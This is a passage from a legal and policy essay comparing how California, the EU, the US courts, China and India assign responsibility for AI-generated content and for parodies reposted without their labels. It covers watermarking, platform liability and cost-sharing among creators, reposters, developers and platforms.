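California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024, then postponed its original start date of January 1, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that the first requirements took effect on August 2, 2026, the same day as the European ones. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes SB 1000, which rewrote those requirements and took effect on September 30, the day it was enacted.

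SB 942 applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 extends it to any generative system publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions. Developers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as is technically feasible, and offer a free tool that can verify it. Unlike Article 50(2), the law doesn't require marks in text. California's marks must include the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, while the European code requires only a record of AI origin and encourages the rest.

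The two also differ on visible labels. California's SB 942 required developers to give users the option of adding one, and SB 1000 removed that requirement. The European drafters encourage developers to offer the option. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, worried that visible labels make labelled content look suspect and unlabelled content look genuine, whether or not it is.

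Becker's worry matters for satire, because an honest satirist who pressed the button could look less trustworthy than a fraud who didn't. But the button was the easiest way for an amateur to put a notice inside the picture, where a careless reposter would copy it too. I think California was wrong to drop the requirement, since it only made developers offer a choice, and they could have offered "parody" beside "AI-generated".

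### Origin and genre

The same California committee summarised the state's plan for AI content as "label all GenAI content 'fake'". That label would be accurate but not very informative on a parody that has lost its caption. A hidden mark, like the EU's visible icon, shows that AI made or altered a clip, but not whether its maker was joking.

Knowing that a clip is AI-made is sometimes enough for viewers to realise that it is false. If viewers of Musk's post had learned that software had produced Harris's voice, most would have worked out that she never called herself a diversity hire. Critics of marking tend to understate this benefit. But a detector doesn't check whether a clip's content is true. It would give the same result for the AI-made video of Chuck Schumer, which used his real words, and for the fake Biden call that told New Hampshire voters to stay home.

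Marks are even less useful for a film like the Gaza one. A detector would only have confirmed that the film was AI-generated, which viewers already knew, and they could still have thought that the president's staff had made it.

The code encourages developers to add details about a work's origin to the metadata, and they could also include a field where the user declares "satire" or "fiction". The declaration would stay with any copy that kept its metadata. But the developer would be relying on the user's word, and the account that invented a petrol price for Friedrich Merz would have made the same declaration. The creator still has to declare the genre honestly, and a developer can only make it easier to record and harder to lose.

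### Tools that run without the developer

The claim that developers can mark every output assumes that they run the software. Many publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download and run. When Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, a separate step in the accompanying script added a watermark, and a user could turn that step off by deleting a line of code. Researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria later trained a watermark into the part of such a model that draws the final image. Deleting a line of code doesn't remove this watermark, but someone who has the weights can still retrain that part of the model to remove it.

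The EU's Article 50 covers open-source systems, but under the guidelines it does not cover a company that publishes only a model, without the software that turns it into a usable system. The Commission still encourages such a company to build in marks. Whoever turns the model into an app for others becomes the provider and must add the marks. It is much less clear that an authority could do anything about one person who assembles the parts on a home computer.

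The code also has a looser rule for open-source developers, who need not forbid users to remove metadata and can instead describe keeping it as good practice in their documentation. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, listed open-weight models among four areas where it wanted a late draft strengthened.

California regulates both developers who license their AI systems and websites that distribute such systems. A developer who knows that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, and the licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. The developer has no duty to look for violations. From January 1, 2027, under a 2025 amendment that CalMatters tracks, websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required disclosures, though copies already on people's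 computers will keep working.

The availability of unmarked tools is a serious objection to marking as a defence against deliberate fakes, because a competent forger will choose one. The objection is weaker when the work began as honest fiction. Kohls had no reason to avoid a marked voice generator, and most people who repost a clip don't process it to defeat a watermark. The greater danger is that people who get used to checking for marks may take an unmarked clip as real, which would make satire produced with a model run at home more convincing than before.

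### Defamation and the clip a user ordered

Suppose Harris had sued the company whose software cloned her voice. Only a copy without the title could have been defamatory, and the company had no control over the file by the time anyone posted one. Strictly, the company communicated the words to a third person when it delivered the audio to Kohls, but he had chosen the words himself and could not have mistaken them for a report about her.

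Older cases about equipment also favour the developer. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), a man used leased telephone equipment to play recorded attacks on a bishop to anyone who rang. New York's highest court held that the telephone company had not published them. One judge compared the company to the makers of typewriters and photocopiers, who would not be liable for a customer's libel even if they knew about it. Voice-cloning software that reads out a user's script is similar, but unlike a typewriter it also supplies the voice, such as that of a vice president.

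The comparison fails when the tool supplies the accusation. A user might ask for a funny film of the mayor at work and get an unrequested scene of the mayor taking a bribe. Chief Judge Kozinski's test of material contribution leads to a similar distinction under Section 230. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates content does more than choose or arrange it, and so might fall outside its protection. His point is weaker against a developer whose tool only reproduces the user's words.

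A public figure who sued the developer would have to prove that it knew the clip was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that produces millions of clips a day knows nothing about most of them. It could learn about one from a complaint, but it can't recall the copies.

Under general law, then, responsibility returns to the people who wrote and posted the clip. Dickinson (2026) would probably accept this. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that long-standing rules of tort and fraud are ready for deepfakes, and that laws written for one technology date quickly and favour large incumbents. His warning about incumbents has some force here, because California has just extended to small developers duties that it wrote for companies with over a million users. But tort law offers little to viewers misled by a parody that has lost its mark, and marking is meant to reduce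 the number of such viewers.

### Suits over what chatbots say

People have sued developers for defamation, but over false answers to factual questions rather than labelled fiction. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it wrongly described Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found that it was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because he had been warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had suffered no damage.

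Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August without a court ruling on his claim, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google over false statements that included accusations of sexual assault. In November Google asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still at that early stage at the end of 2025.

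In these disputes, the users wanted facts, and the companies' systems supplied the accusations. A satirist, by contrast, knowingly asks for a falsehood and decides how to present it. A win for Starbuck against Google would therefore do little to help a politician suing over a parody, unless the tool had added an accusation the satirist hadn't asked for.

However, OpenAI won *Walters* partly because the only reader had seen the warnings. If he had pasted the answer into a post and left them out, his readers would not have known about them, like people who saw only Musk's copy of the Harris video.

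## The case for holding platforms responsible

Developers lose control of a clip when the user downloads it, but platforms still control the copies posted on them. They store these copies, decide which users see them and sell advertising around them. People who hold the fourth main view therefore think platforms should do the most to stop labelled fiction from passing as fact.

### What a platform controls

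Few reposters have an audience as large as Musk's, so most copies reach many people only if the platform recommends them. TikTok's main feed, for example, consists largely of videos that TikTok's software picks from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. A recommendation system can show an unlabelled clip to half a million strangers when the person who left out the label might have misled only a few friends.

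Platforms also earn money when people mistake fiction for fact. If people believe a post about a fake flood, it brings in as much advertising money as a post about a real one, and several platforms share that money with whoever posted it. A newspaper editor who put a doctored photograph on the front page would not escape blame by saying that a reader had sent it in.

The strongest part of the argument is that a platform can know where a post came from when its viewers don't. Kohls's post presented his video as a parody, but people who saw only Musk's post saw what looked like a campaign advertisement. X held both posts, and Musk's linked to Kohls's. Software can find such pairs. Since 2007 YouTube has run Content ID, which compares uploads with recordings that copyright owners supply. If it can recognise a song playing in a wedding video, a similar system could recognise a parody reposted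 without its title. Matching is harder when a reposter has trimmed or mirrored the film, and it fails when the original is on another company's service.

In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), the English Court of Appeal held that a golf club's owners had become publishers of a verse on the club wall by leaving it up when they could easily have taken it down. The verse hinted that a member named Byrne had told the police about the club's illegal gambling machines. Byrne still lost, because it is not defamatory to say that a man reported a crime. A duty to take down unlawful posts would likewise not cover most copies of parodies, which are misleading but lawful.

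### Complaints under Section 230

American law nearly took the same approach as the golf club case. In 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy, an early online service, was the publisher of its users' messages because it screened them for offensive content. The ruling gave services an incentive to screen nothing. Nguyen (2026) notes in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Congress passed Section 230 the next year partly to remove that incentive.

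In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about harmful posts. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody used an America Online message board to advertise T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number without his knowledge. Callers abused and threatened him, and new advertisements appeared after he complained. The court reasoned that a service that became liable once notified would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about.

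Under that rule, X would not have become liable for defamation over Musk's post even if Harris had complained every day. The rule has an exception for intellectual property, among others, which a creator who objects to a bare copy might use. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that wants protection from copyright damages must promptly remove an infringing copy when the owner sends a proper notice. Avital and Vromen could have sent such a notice about the Gaza film, though there are doubts about who owns AI-made images.

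Since May 2026, a US law, the Take It Down Act, has also required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not cover a political parody reposted without its caption, however many people it misleads.

### California's removal law

California tried to do more for elections with AB 2655, the companion to its law on people who post fakes. It applied to platforms with at least a million users in the state. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, whose lawyers represent Rumble and the satirists, Californians could report a "materially deceptive" fake of a candidate, an elected official or an election official. The platform had to reply within 36 hours and, if it knew the post met the definition or recklessly disregarded that fact, remove it within 72 hours.

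The removal duty began 120 days before an election. Outside that period a platform could keep the post but had to add a notice that it was manipulated and not authentic. Candidates, officials and prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these duties, but the law gave them no right to damages.

Musk first posted the Harris video 102 days before the election, so the removal period would have covered it if the law had been in force. It is less clear whether the video qualified for removal, because lawmakers exempted satire and parody without defining either or addressing parodies that have lost their labels. X could have left Musk's copy up if the exemption applied to the video itself, but would have had to remove it and keep the original if the exemption depended on how each post presented the video. But the law also required platforms to find and remove "identical or substantially similar"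 versions of deceptive content they had already taken down. Software that compares only pictures and sound would have matched Kohls's labelled post as easily as an unlabelled one.

In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California declared that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 and barred the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble. Judge Mendez reasoned that taking down a post is what publishers do, that adding a label is "similar to editing posts", and that the reporting duty depended on the removal and labelling duties.

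According to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*, he also said of the platforms, "They don't have anything to do with these videos". That fairly describes Rumble. It fits X less well, because Musk, who owns X, had given the Harris video most of its audience, although he and the company are legally separate.

On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 does not punish editorial choices because it leaves platforms no editorial discretion over the content it covers. It also argues that platforms need only respond to reports, not search for fakes. Rumble's lawyers answer that taking away a publisher's choice interferes with publishing as much as punishing the choice does. Rumble has the stronger argument under current precedent. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty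 behind it would require a platform to monitor what other people post, and a company can hardly decide whether a reported film is deceptive without examining it.

### Recommendation as the platform's own speech

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, so a claimant might sue over the platform's own decision to recommend a film. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, accepted an argument of this kind in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after imitating a "blackout challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok's For You feed had recommended the video to her.

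The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided earlier that summer, in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' curation of some feeds as their own expression. They reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's speech, it is not information from somebody else, and Section 230 does not protect it. They suggested that TikTok's position might have been stronger if the girl had found the video by searching.

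The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The claimant's father was one of nine people murdered at a church in Charleston, and she alleged that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised the killer. The court held that ranking and arranging posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claims.

Even a court that followed *Anderson* would have to find that the recommendation was itself a legal wrong, and promoting an unlabelled parody without knowing it is false would rarely count as defamation of a public figure. *Anderson* would help a claimant more in cases of physical harm, for instance if an invented evacuation order sent people onto a dangerous road and the platform already knew the order was fiction.

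Treating the feed as speech could also help platforms, since the First Amendment protects speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a trade in which a platform gives up some Section 230 protection for its own additions and gains constitutional protection for them. The law firm also points to an August 2026 order in which Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts algorithmic feeds for minors without parental consent. If other judges follow him, platforms may give up some Section 230 protection without gaining constitutional protection in return.

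### *California v. Meta*

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Meta in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The ruling concerned when a platform can use Section 230, not what the law covers. Thousands of lawsuits allege, among other things, that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed, and Meta appealed without waiting for a final judgment.

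Meta argued that the words "No cause of action may be brought", in the part of Section 230 that deals with inconsistent state laws, protect a platform from having to go through a lawsuit at all. Nguyen read them as a rule about which law prevails when state and federal law conflict. She held that Section 230 gives platforms a defence to liability but no right to avoid being sued, and wrote that Congress has plainly granted such a right in other statutes. Meta can still raise Section 230 in the trial court and on appeal once the case ends. The judges didn't decide whether the claims against Meta are sound.

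The EFF fears that the cost of fighting such cases will lead services to remove more user posts. The effect on parody should be modest, though, because defamation claims over user posts are the kind Section 230 most clearly bars, and trial judges often dismiss them early. The ruling also does little for California's defence of AB 2655, because Nguyen described the sentence Meta relied on as a preemption provision, and Mendez struck the law down partly under that provision.

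### Notice in Europe

The EU adopted the notice-based liability that the Fourth Circuit had rejected in *Zeran*. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, hosts are not liable for what users post as long as they do not know it is illegal, and they keep that protection if they act quickly once they find out. Article 16 requires them to let anyone report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a diligent host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

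These rules do little about context stripping because they cover only illegal content. EU law contains no general ban on false pictures, so a convincing film of a flood that never happened may be legal even without its caption. An unlabelled copy of a political parody might be defamatory in some member states, but to be sure, a moderator would have to know how the country's courts treat satire and how an ordinary viewer would understand the clip. That comes close to the detailed legal examination that Article 16 does not require of hosts.

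The AI Act does not make the copy illegal either. Its labelling duty applies to the creator who used the AI tool, and according to recital 136 that duty should not influence a host's decision about whether particular content is illegal. A viewer could report the unlabelled copy and prove that it began as a joke, and the platform could still correctly reply that it does not have to remove it.

Article 35 of the Digital Services Act applies even when content is legal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them. Article 35(1)(k) lists a measure well suited to fiction reposted without its original context. Platforms can put "prominent markings" on generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real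 people or events and falsely appear authentic, and give users an easy way to flag such content. This applies no matter who posted the clip or whether the original had a label.

But the marking is only one of the listed measures that a platform may adopt. The Commission judges whether the company's precautions are adequate overall, so X might comply with Article 35 and still miss a film like the Harris video. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data.

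### The Russmedia judgment

Three days before that fine, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case much like Zeran's. In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A higher court reversed the award because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host, and she appealed.

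The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Data protection* (2025) that Russmedia was responsible under data protection law for the personal data in advertisements on its marketplace. A marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement if neither is true and no other exception applies. It must also take steps to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. The protection for hosts is no defence, and Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) links this to the rule now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. Russmedia may have to pay even though it acted within the hour, whereas America Online owed Zeran nothing after repeated complaints.

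It is unclear how far the judgment reaches beyond marketplaces. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, stresses that it concerned sensitive data, for which the law normally requires explicit consent. But the judges based Russmedia's responsibility partly on terms of use that let it copy, alter and distribute what users posted, and many other sites have similar terms. They also said the required checks would not amount to general monitoring. Woods points out that they did not explain why, although a company might have to scan everything to find posts that contain sensitive data. British courts may consider the judgment but need not follow it.

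If it does apply to social media, it could severely restrict satire. EU law treats health, religion, sex life and political opinions as sensitive, and a claim about someone's sex life counts even if it is false. By the same reasoning, a parody in which an AI-made chancellor confesses to a secret illness contains sensitive data about the real chancellor. The platform would need his explicit consent before publishing it, which few politicians would give. The creator's label would not help, because the duty applies whether or not viewers believe the claim.

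Article 85 of the EU's data protection regulation requires member states to make exemptions for journalism, art and literature where these are needed to protect free expression. The exemptions should cover most satire, but somebody would have to decide before publication whether a joke qualified. The invented flood would not raise this problem because it contains nobody's personal data. *Russmedia* may therefore greatly help people whose faces appear in sexual fakes but do very little for viewers who mistake fiction for news.

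### Keeping the marks

A less demanding law would require platforms only to preserve developers' marks. The European Commission encourages this but does not require it. California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, goes further. From January 1, 2027, it requires social networks, search engines and some other services with more than two million monthly users to check uploads for origin data that follows a recognised standard. These services must tell users when reliable data shows that AI made or substantially altered a work, and let users inspect that data. They may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. SB 1000 revised the same act in September 2026, so these details may have changed.

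The ban on stripping metadata seems the safest of these duties from a Section 230 challenge. A platform usually loses metadata when it compresses a file, which is an engineering decision and involves no opinion about the post. The duty to tell users is closer to the compulsory labels that Mendez compared to editing. California could reply that the notice discloses what is already in the file, whatever the subject, and that nobody at the platform has to judge whether a candidate said something, as AB 2655 required.

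AB 853 would help viewers find out that Harris's voice was AI-generated, if Musk's copy still had the mark. It would not restore Kohls's title, and a platform can't preserve a mark that was already lost when the reposter screen-recorded the video.

### Platforms' own rules

Platforms have their own rules, which apply whether or not a post is illegal. YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI-made or altered content in March 2024, with a more prominent label for topics such as elections. TikTok has a similar rule, and in May 2024 it began using signed metadata to label some uploads automatically. In April 2025 X told parody accounts to put a word such as "parody" at the start of their names.

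Most of these rules rely on the uploader to declare that a clip is synthetic. That works for a satirist who already labels her films. But when someone reposts one without its title, the platform asks the reposter for the declaration, and a reposter who believes the film is real will not make it. The parody account's name does not help people who see a downloaded copy either.

Meta has a more extensive system for detecting and labelling AI content, but its Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, has described its weaknesses. Meta detects AI automatically only in still images. Video gets the ordinary "AI Info" label if the uploader admits to using AI or the video reaches Meta's policy staff. Only those staff can apply the stronger "High Risk" labels, which are for altered media that could seriously mislead the public about something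 important.

The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, from November 2025, concerned footage of a Serbian protest. After the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was sent to The Hague, somebody added chants of his name, a patriotic Filipino song and the word "Netherland". A user reshared the edited video with only three pleading-face emojis. The Board agreed with Meta that the post could stay up but thought it needed a "High-Risk" label. Fact-checkers had rated similar videos false, but Meta had not extended those ratings to this one because details such as the music or caption differed.

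In March 2026 the Oversight Board went further in a decision about an AI-made video that seemed to show the Israeli city of Haifa in ruins. A Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted the video during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, and it drew more than 700,000 views. It closely resembled a video from TikTok. Six users reported it nine times, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports, and the overloaded fact-checkers never got to it. Meta looked at the video only after the Board took the case, and by then considered it too late for a label to matter.

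The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video unlabelled. When the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta disabled three accounts for spam, misrepresentation and other violations, which removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme. WITNESS notes that the Board can overturn Meta's decision on a particular post, but that Meta may reject the Board's wider recommendations.

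Neither decision involved satire, but Meta's way of extending fact-checks shows how easily a platform can mishandle a labelled joke. Outside the United States, fact-checkers can rate a video alone or together with its caption. Meta applies a rating of the video alone to almost every post containing it, but applies a rating of the combination only to posts that share both. If a fact-checker had rated the Harris video alone as false, Meta could have applied that rating to Kohls's labelled post as well as to unlabelled copies. A rating that covered the caption too would have missed copies with different captions.

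The fact-checkers have a better option in their "Satire" rating. It would be accurate on the original and on every copy, and the Board doesn't list it among the ratings that may lead Meta to show a post to fewer people.

### Labelling a copy instead of deleting it

The main objection to any duty on platforms is that they will delete lawful jokes to protect themselves. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, predicts "systematic over-removal" under laws like AB 2655 in its *Amicus Brief in Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union raised a similar concern while the bill was before the legislature. Platforms could be sued for keeping a deceptive post but faced no penalty for deleting a harmless parody. Candidates could also report their opponents' supporters.

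Rumble told the court that its users upload about 12,000 hours of material a day and that its staff enforce its rules by hand. Watching one day's uploads would take 1,500 people eight hours each, but AB 2655 required a platform to assess only what people reported. Even a few reports could be difficult to assess, because Rumble's staff would have had to learn what any of at least 866 candidates in 2026 had really said, and they knew of no software that could do it for them. This evidence is a forecast by a company that opposed the law, not a record of jokes it deleted, but the incentives the company describes are real.

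Supporters of platform responsibility reply that a company can label a copy or slow its spread instead of deleting it. A joke labelled by mistake stays online. The Oversight Board preferred a label to removal in both of its cases. Meta's labels do not reduce a post's reach, although people who try to share a labelled post may see a warning first. Some Board members wanted Meta to stop recommending such posts as well. Meta had temporarily shown the Duterte video lower in feeds outside the United States while it waited for a fact-check that never came.

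Satirists have reason to distrust both notices and demotion. A notice that a parody "is not authentic" interrupts it as much as a label the creator had to add, and a satirist may never learn that a platform has reduced her audience. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses the second problem. Platforms must normally give users reasons when they demote a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules, and most must let users challenge the decision.

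A narrower remedy would be for platforms to restore the creator's own label. When a platform matches an unlabelled copy to an earlier post, it could add a line such as "The original poster called this a parody", with a link. Its staff would not need to decide what Harris had said or whether the film was good satire, and the notice would not change the original post. It would even help with copies of the invented petrol price, since viewers would see the disclaimer that the account had kept on its profile page.

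A dishonest politician could exploit the remedy. His staff might post a genuine recording of him as a "parody" before journalists published it, then wait for the platform to attach that word to the journalists' copies. Platforms could reduce this danger by naming the account that made the parody claim and giving journalists a quick way to contest it. In the United States, under Mendez's reasoning about labels, adoption of the remedy would probably have to be voluntary. In the EU, the Commission could press the largest platforms to adopt it under Article 35, and those that already match uploads for copyright owners could hardly call it impractical.

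## The case for dividing responsibility along the chain

A platform can restore a satirist's label only if the satirist wrote one, and it can find AI-made copies more easily if the developer marked the original. People who hold the fifth main view would divide responsibility because the platform depends on the others in this way. They argue that each actor controls one safeguard and any safeguard can fail, so a law that binds only one actor does not protect viewers when that actor's safeguard fails.

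Suppose a satirist who earns her living from an online channel uses an AI video tool to show her town's mayor banning private cars from Monday and letting each household keep one steering wheel as a souvenir. A strip along the bottom reads "Satire, made with AI". A stranger screen-records the video, crops off the strip and reposts the clip without comment. The platform recommends the copy, which gets two million views, and town hall staff spend a week answering calls about it.

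The satirist had labelled her work, so if the law applied only to her, nobody would have broken it. But her label was at the edge, where it could easily be cropped out. The developer had put signed metadata in the file, but it was lost in the screen recording. The stranger uses a false name. The platform's staff had never seen the original and couldn't tell whether the mayor had changed his transport policy.

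### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, he argued, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected simply blaming the person at the top, who may have known little, or the whole organisation, which lets guilty members hide among innocent ones.

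Thompson preferred to judge people one at a time. He asked whether someone's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He distrusted the excuse that somebody else would have done the same anyway, which reposters and platforms both tend to use.

The stranger is most to blame on this test, because the notice they cropped off was one anyone could read. The satirist contributed too, but she told her viewers the truth, and the strongest criticism of her is that she might have foreseen the crop. The platform did most of the spreading without knowing that the notice had been removed. Its ignorance is a weaker excuse if its managers chose not to look for such copies.

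Judgements of blame don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility is not a bucket that empties as people take their portions. The stranger can be wholly to blame for cropping the clip while the platform is also to blame for promoting it without checking it. Shares of damages do have to add up, because the sum to be paid is fixed.

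### What each precaution costs

Thompson's test applies to what people have already done. Calabresi's rule of charging the cheapest avoider is more useful to a legislator deciding who should act next time. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the rule in a 1972 article, proposing that courts ask who was best placed both to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the comparison.

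If every precaution is unreliable, the least burdensome protection may be for several people to each take a modest one, even though the rule seems to pick out one person. Economists call this shared effort joint care, as opposed to cases where one person's effort makes everybody else's pointless.

The mayor's clip illustrates the comparison, with invented figures. Suppose one viewing in ten convinces the viewer that the car ban is real, and each mistake costs an average of 10 cents in phone calls and wasted time. Two million viewings then cause €20,000 of harm. If one satirical clip in 200 does this much harm, the expected harm is €100 per clip. The table gives invented costs for five precautions and the harm each would prevent on its own.

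| Precaution | Cost per clip | Harm prevented if labels work | If reposters usually crop labels | If viewers ignore labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer embeds a hidden mark | €1 | €5 | €5 | €1 |
| Creator sets the label into the scene, for example on the mayor's lectern | €10 | €50 | €10 | €10 |
| Reposter keeps the label | €1 | €20 | €5 | €4 |
| Platform finds copies and labels them | €15 | €40 | €40 | €8 |
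| Platform stops recommending unlabelled copies | €30 | €50 | €50 | €50 |

If labels work, the reposter's duty is the most cost-effective, since it prevents €20 of harm for €1. But it leaves €80 of harm, because many reposters are anonymous or ignore the law. The creator's label costs €10 but leaves only €50 of harm.

Dividing responsibility costs less in total than placing it on the creator or the reposter alone. If each precaution removes a fixed share of whatever harm the others leave, the creator, reposter and developer together spend €12 and reduce the expected harm to €38, for a total cost of €50. The total is €60 if only the creator acts and €81 if only the reposter does. Requiring the platform to label copies as well would cost €15 and prevent another €15.20 of harm, a net gain of only €0.20.

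The result changes if the developer's mark makes the platform's work easier. Suppose the mark lets software pick out AI-made uploads for checking, which cuts the platform's cost from €15 to €8. The platform's duty is then clearly worthwhile, and the developer has saved the platform €7 by spending €1. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* makes a similar argument. The group wants developers to embed signals of origin when a tool creates a clip, so that platforms don't have to rely on detection software that often errs.

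Labels can fail because reposters crop them out or because viewers ignore them. If reposters usually crop them out, the creator's €10 prevents almost no further harm once the developer, reposter and platform have done their part, and the platform becomes the main safeguard because it can restore the labels. If viewers see labels and ignore them, restoring them is a waste of money too, and the only precaution that still prevents much harm is for the platform to stop recommending the copy. Satirists fear this precaution most, and the €30 includes a guess at the value of jokes that a platform would mistakenly stop recommending.

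Which duties are worthwhile also depends on the expected harm. If it were €10 per clip, only the reposter's duty would pay for itself. If it were €1,000, as it might be for a fake evacuation order, all five would. The calculation also makes shared duties look more effective than they are, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. For example, a determined reposter who crops out the label may also mirror the film to defeat the platform's matching software.

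### China's labelling measures

Laws increasingly bind more than one actor. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) coded 409 laws, bills and policies on false or harmful online information. Of those adopted before 2016, 38 per cent covered platforms and 89 per cent covered the people who created the content. Of those adopted from 2023 to 2025, 69 per cent covered platforms and 65 per cent covered creators. The share covering people who knowingly spread falsehoods, whom Thompson's test would blame most, fell from 64 to 35 per cent.

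China comes closest to giving every actor in the chain a duty. Its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on September 1, 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, has a full translation.

Developers must add two labels, one visible and one hidden. According to Inside Privacy, the visible label is required on content that could mislead or confuse the public, and it must be in any file that a user downloads. A mandatory national standard requires a video's opening label to last at least two seconds. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes the developer's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

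Platforms must check each upload's metadata and label the post according to what they find:

- If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform must tell users so.
- If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares that AI made it, the notice must warn that the content may be AI-made.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice must describe the content as suspected AI.

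Only the last of these duties matters for the mayor's clip. According to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said the drafters gave considerable attention to platforms' duties when an uploader's content lacks a proper label.

Users must declare AI-made content when they post it and use the platform's labelling tool. No person or organisation may "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the required labels, or supply tools for doing so. Europe's AI Act has no such direct ban on context stripping. The ban protects only the AI label, however, so cropping "made with AI" from the satirist's strip could break the rule, but cropping "satire" would not. The measures also don't define malice, so a reposter who trimmed the picture to fit a phone screen would have an excuse.

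The measures contain no exception for satire, but a user can ask the developer for a file without the visible label. The developer may supply it after making the user's duties clear in the service agreement, and must keep a record for at least six months. The user still has to declare that the content is AI-generated when posting it, and the platform then displays a notice around it. A satirist who took this route would have kept the label off her picture, but the stranger could have copied it without having to crop anything out.

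The measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the AI developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu were among the companies that had added watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. This shows that large companies complied, but not that the authorities have punished anyone for cropping a label.

### India's safe harbour conditions

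India assigns duties to more parties than it penalises. It amended its IT Rules on February 10, 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. The changes rely on the safe harbour in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which platforms keep only if they take the required care.

The rules define "synthetically generated information" as AI-made or altered audio or video that seems real and depicts a person or event in a way people are likely to take for the real thing. SCC Online (2026) lists exclusions for good-faith editing, illustrative material in documents and training courses, and accessibility improvements, but none for satire.

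A service that offers tools for making AI content must block some of it, including anything that falsely depicts a real person or event in a way that can deceive. It must clearly label the rest and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier, and it must not let users remove either. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether AI made their content, check the answers and label any AI content. A platform that knowingly allows or fails to act on content that breaks these rules has failed to take the required care.

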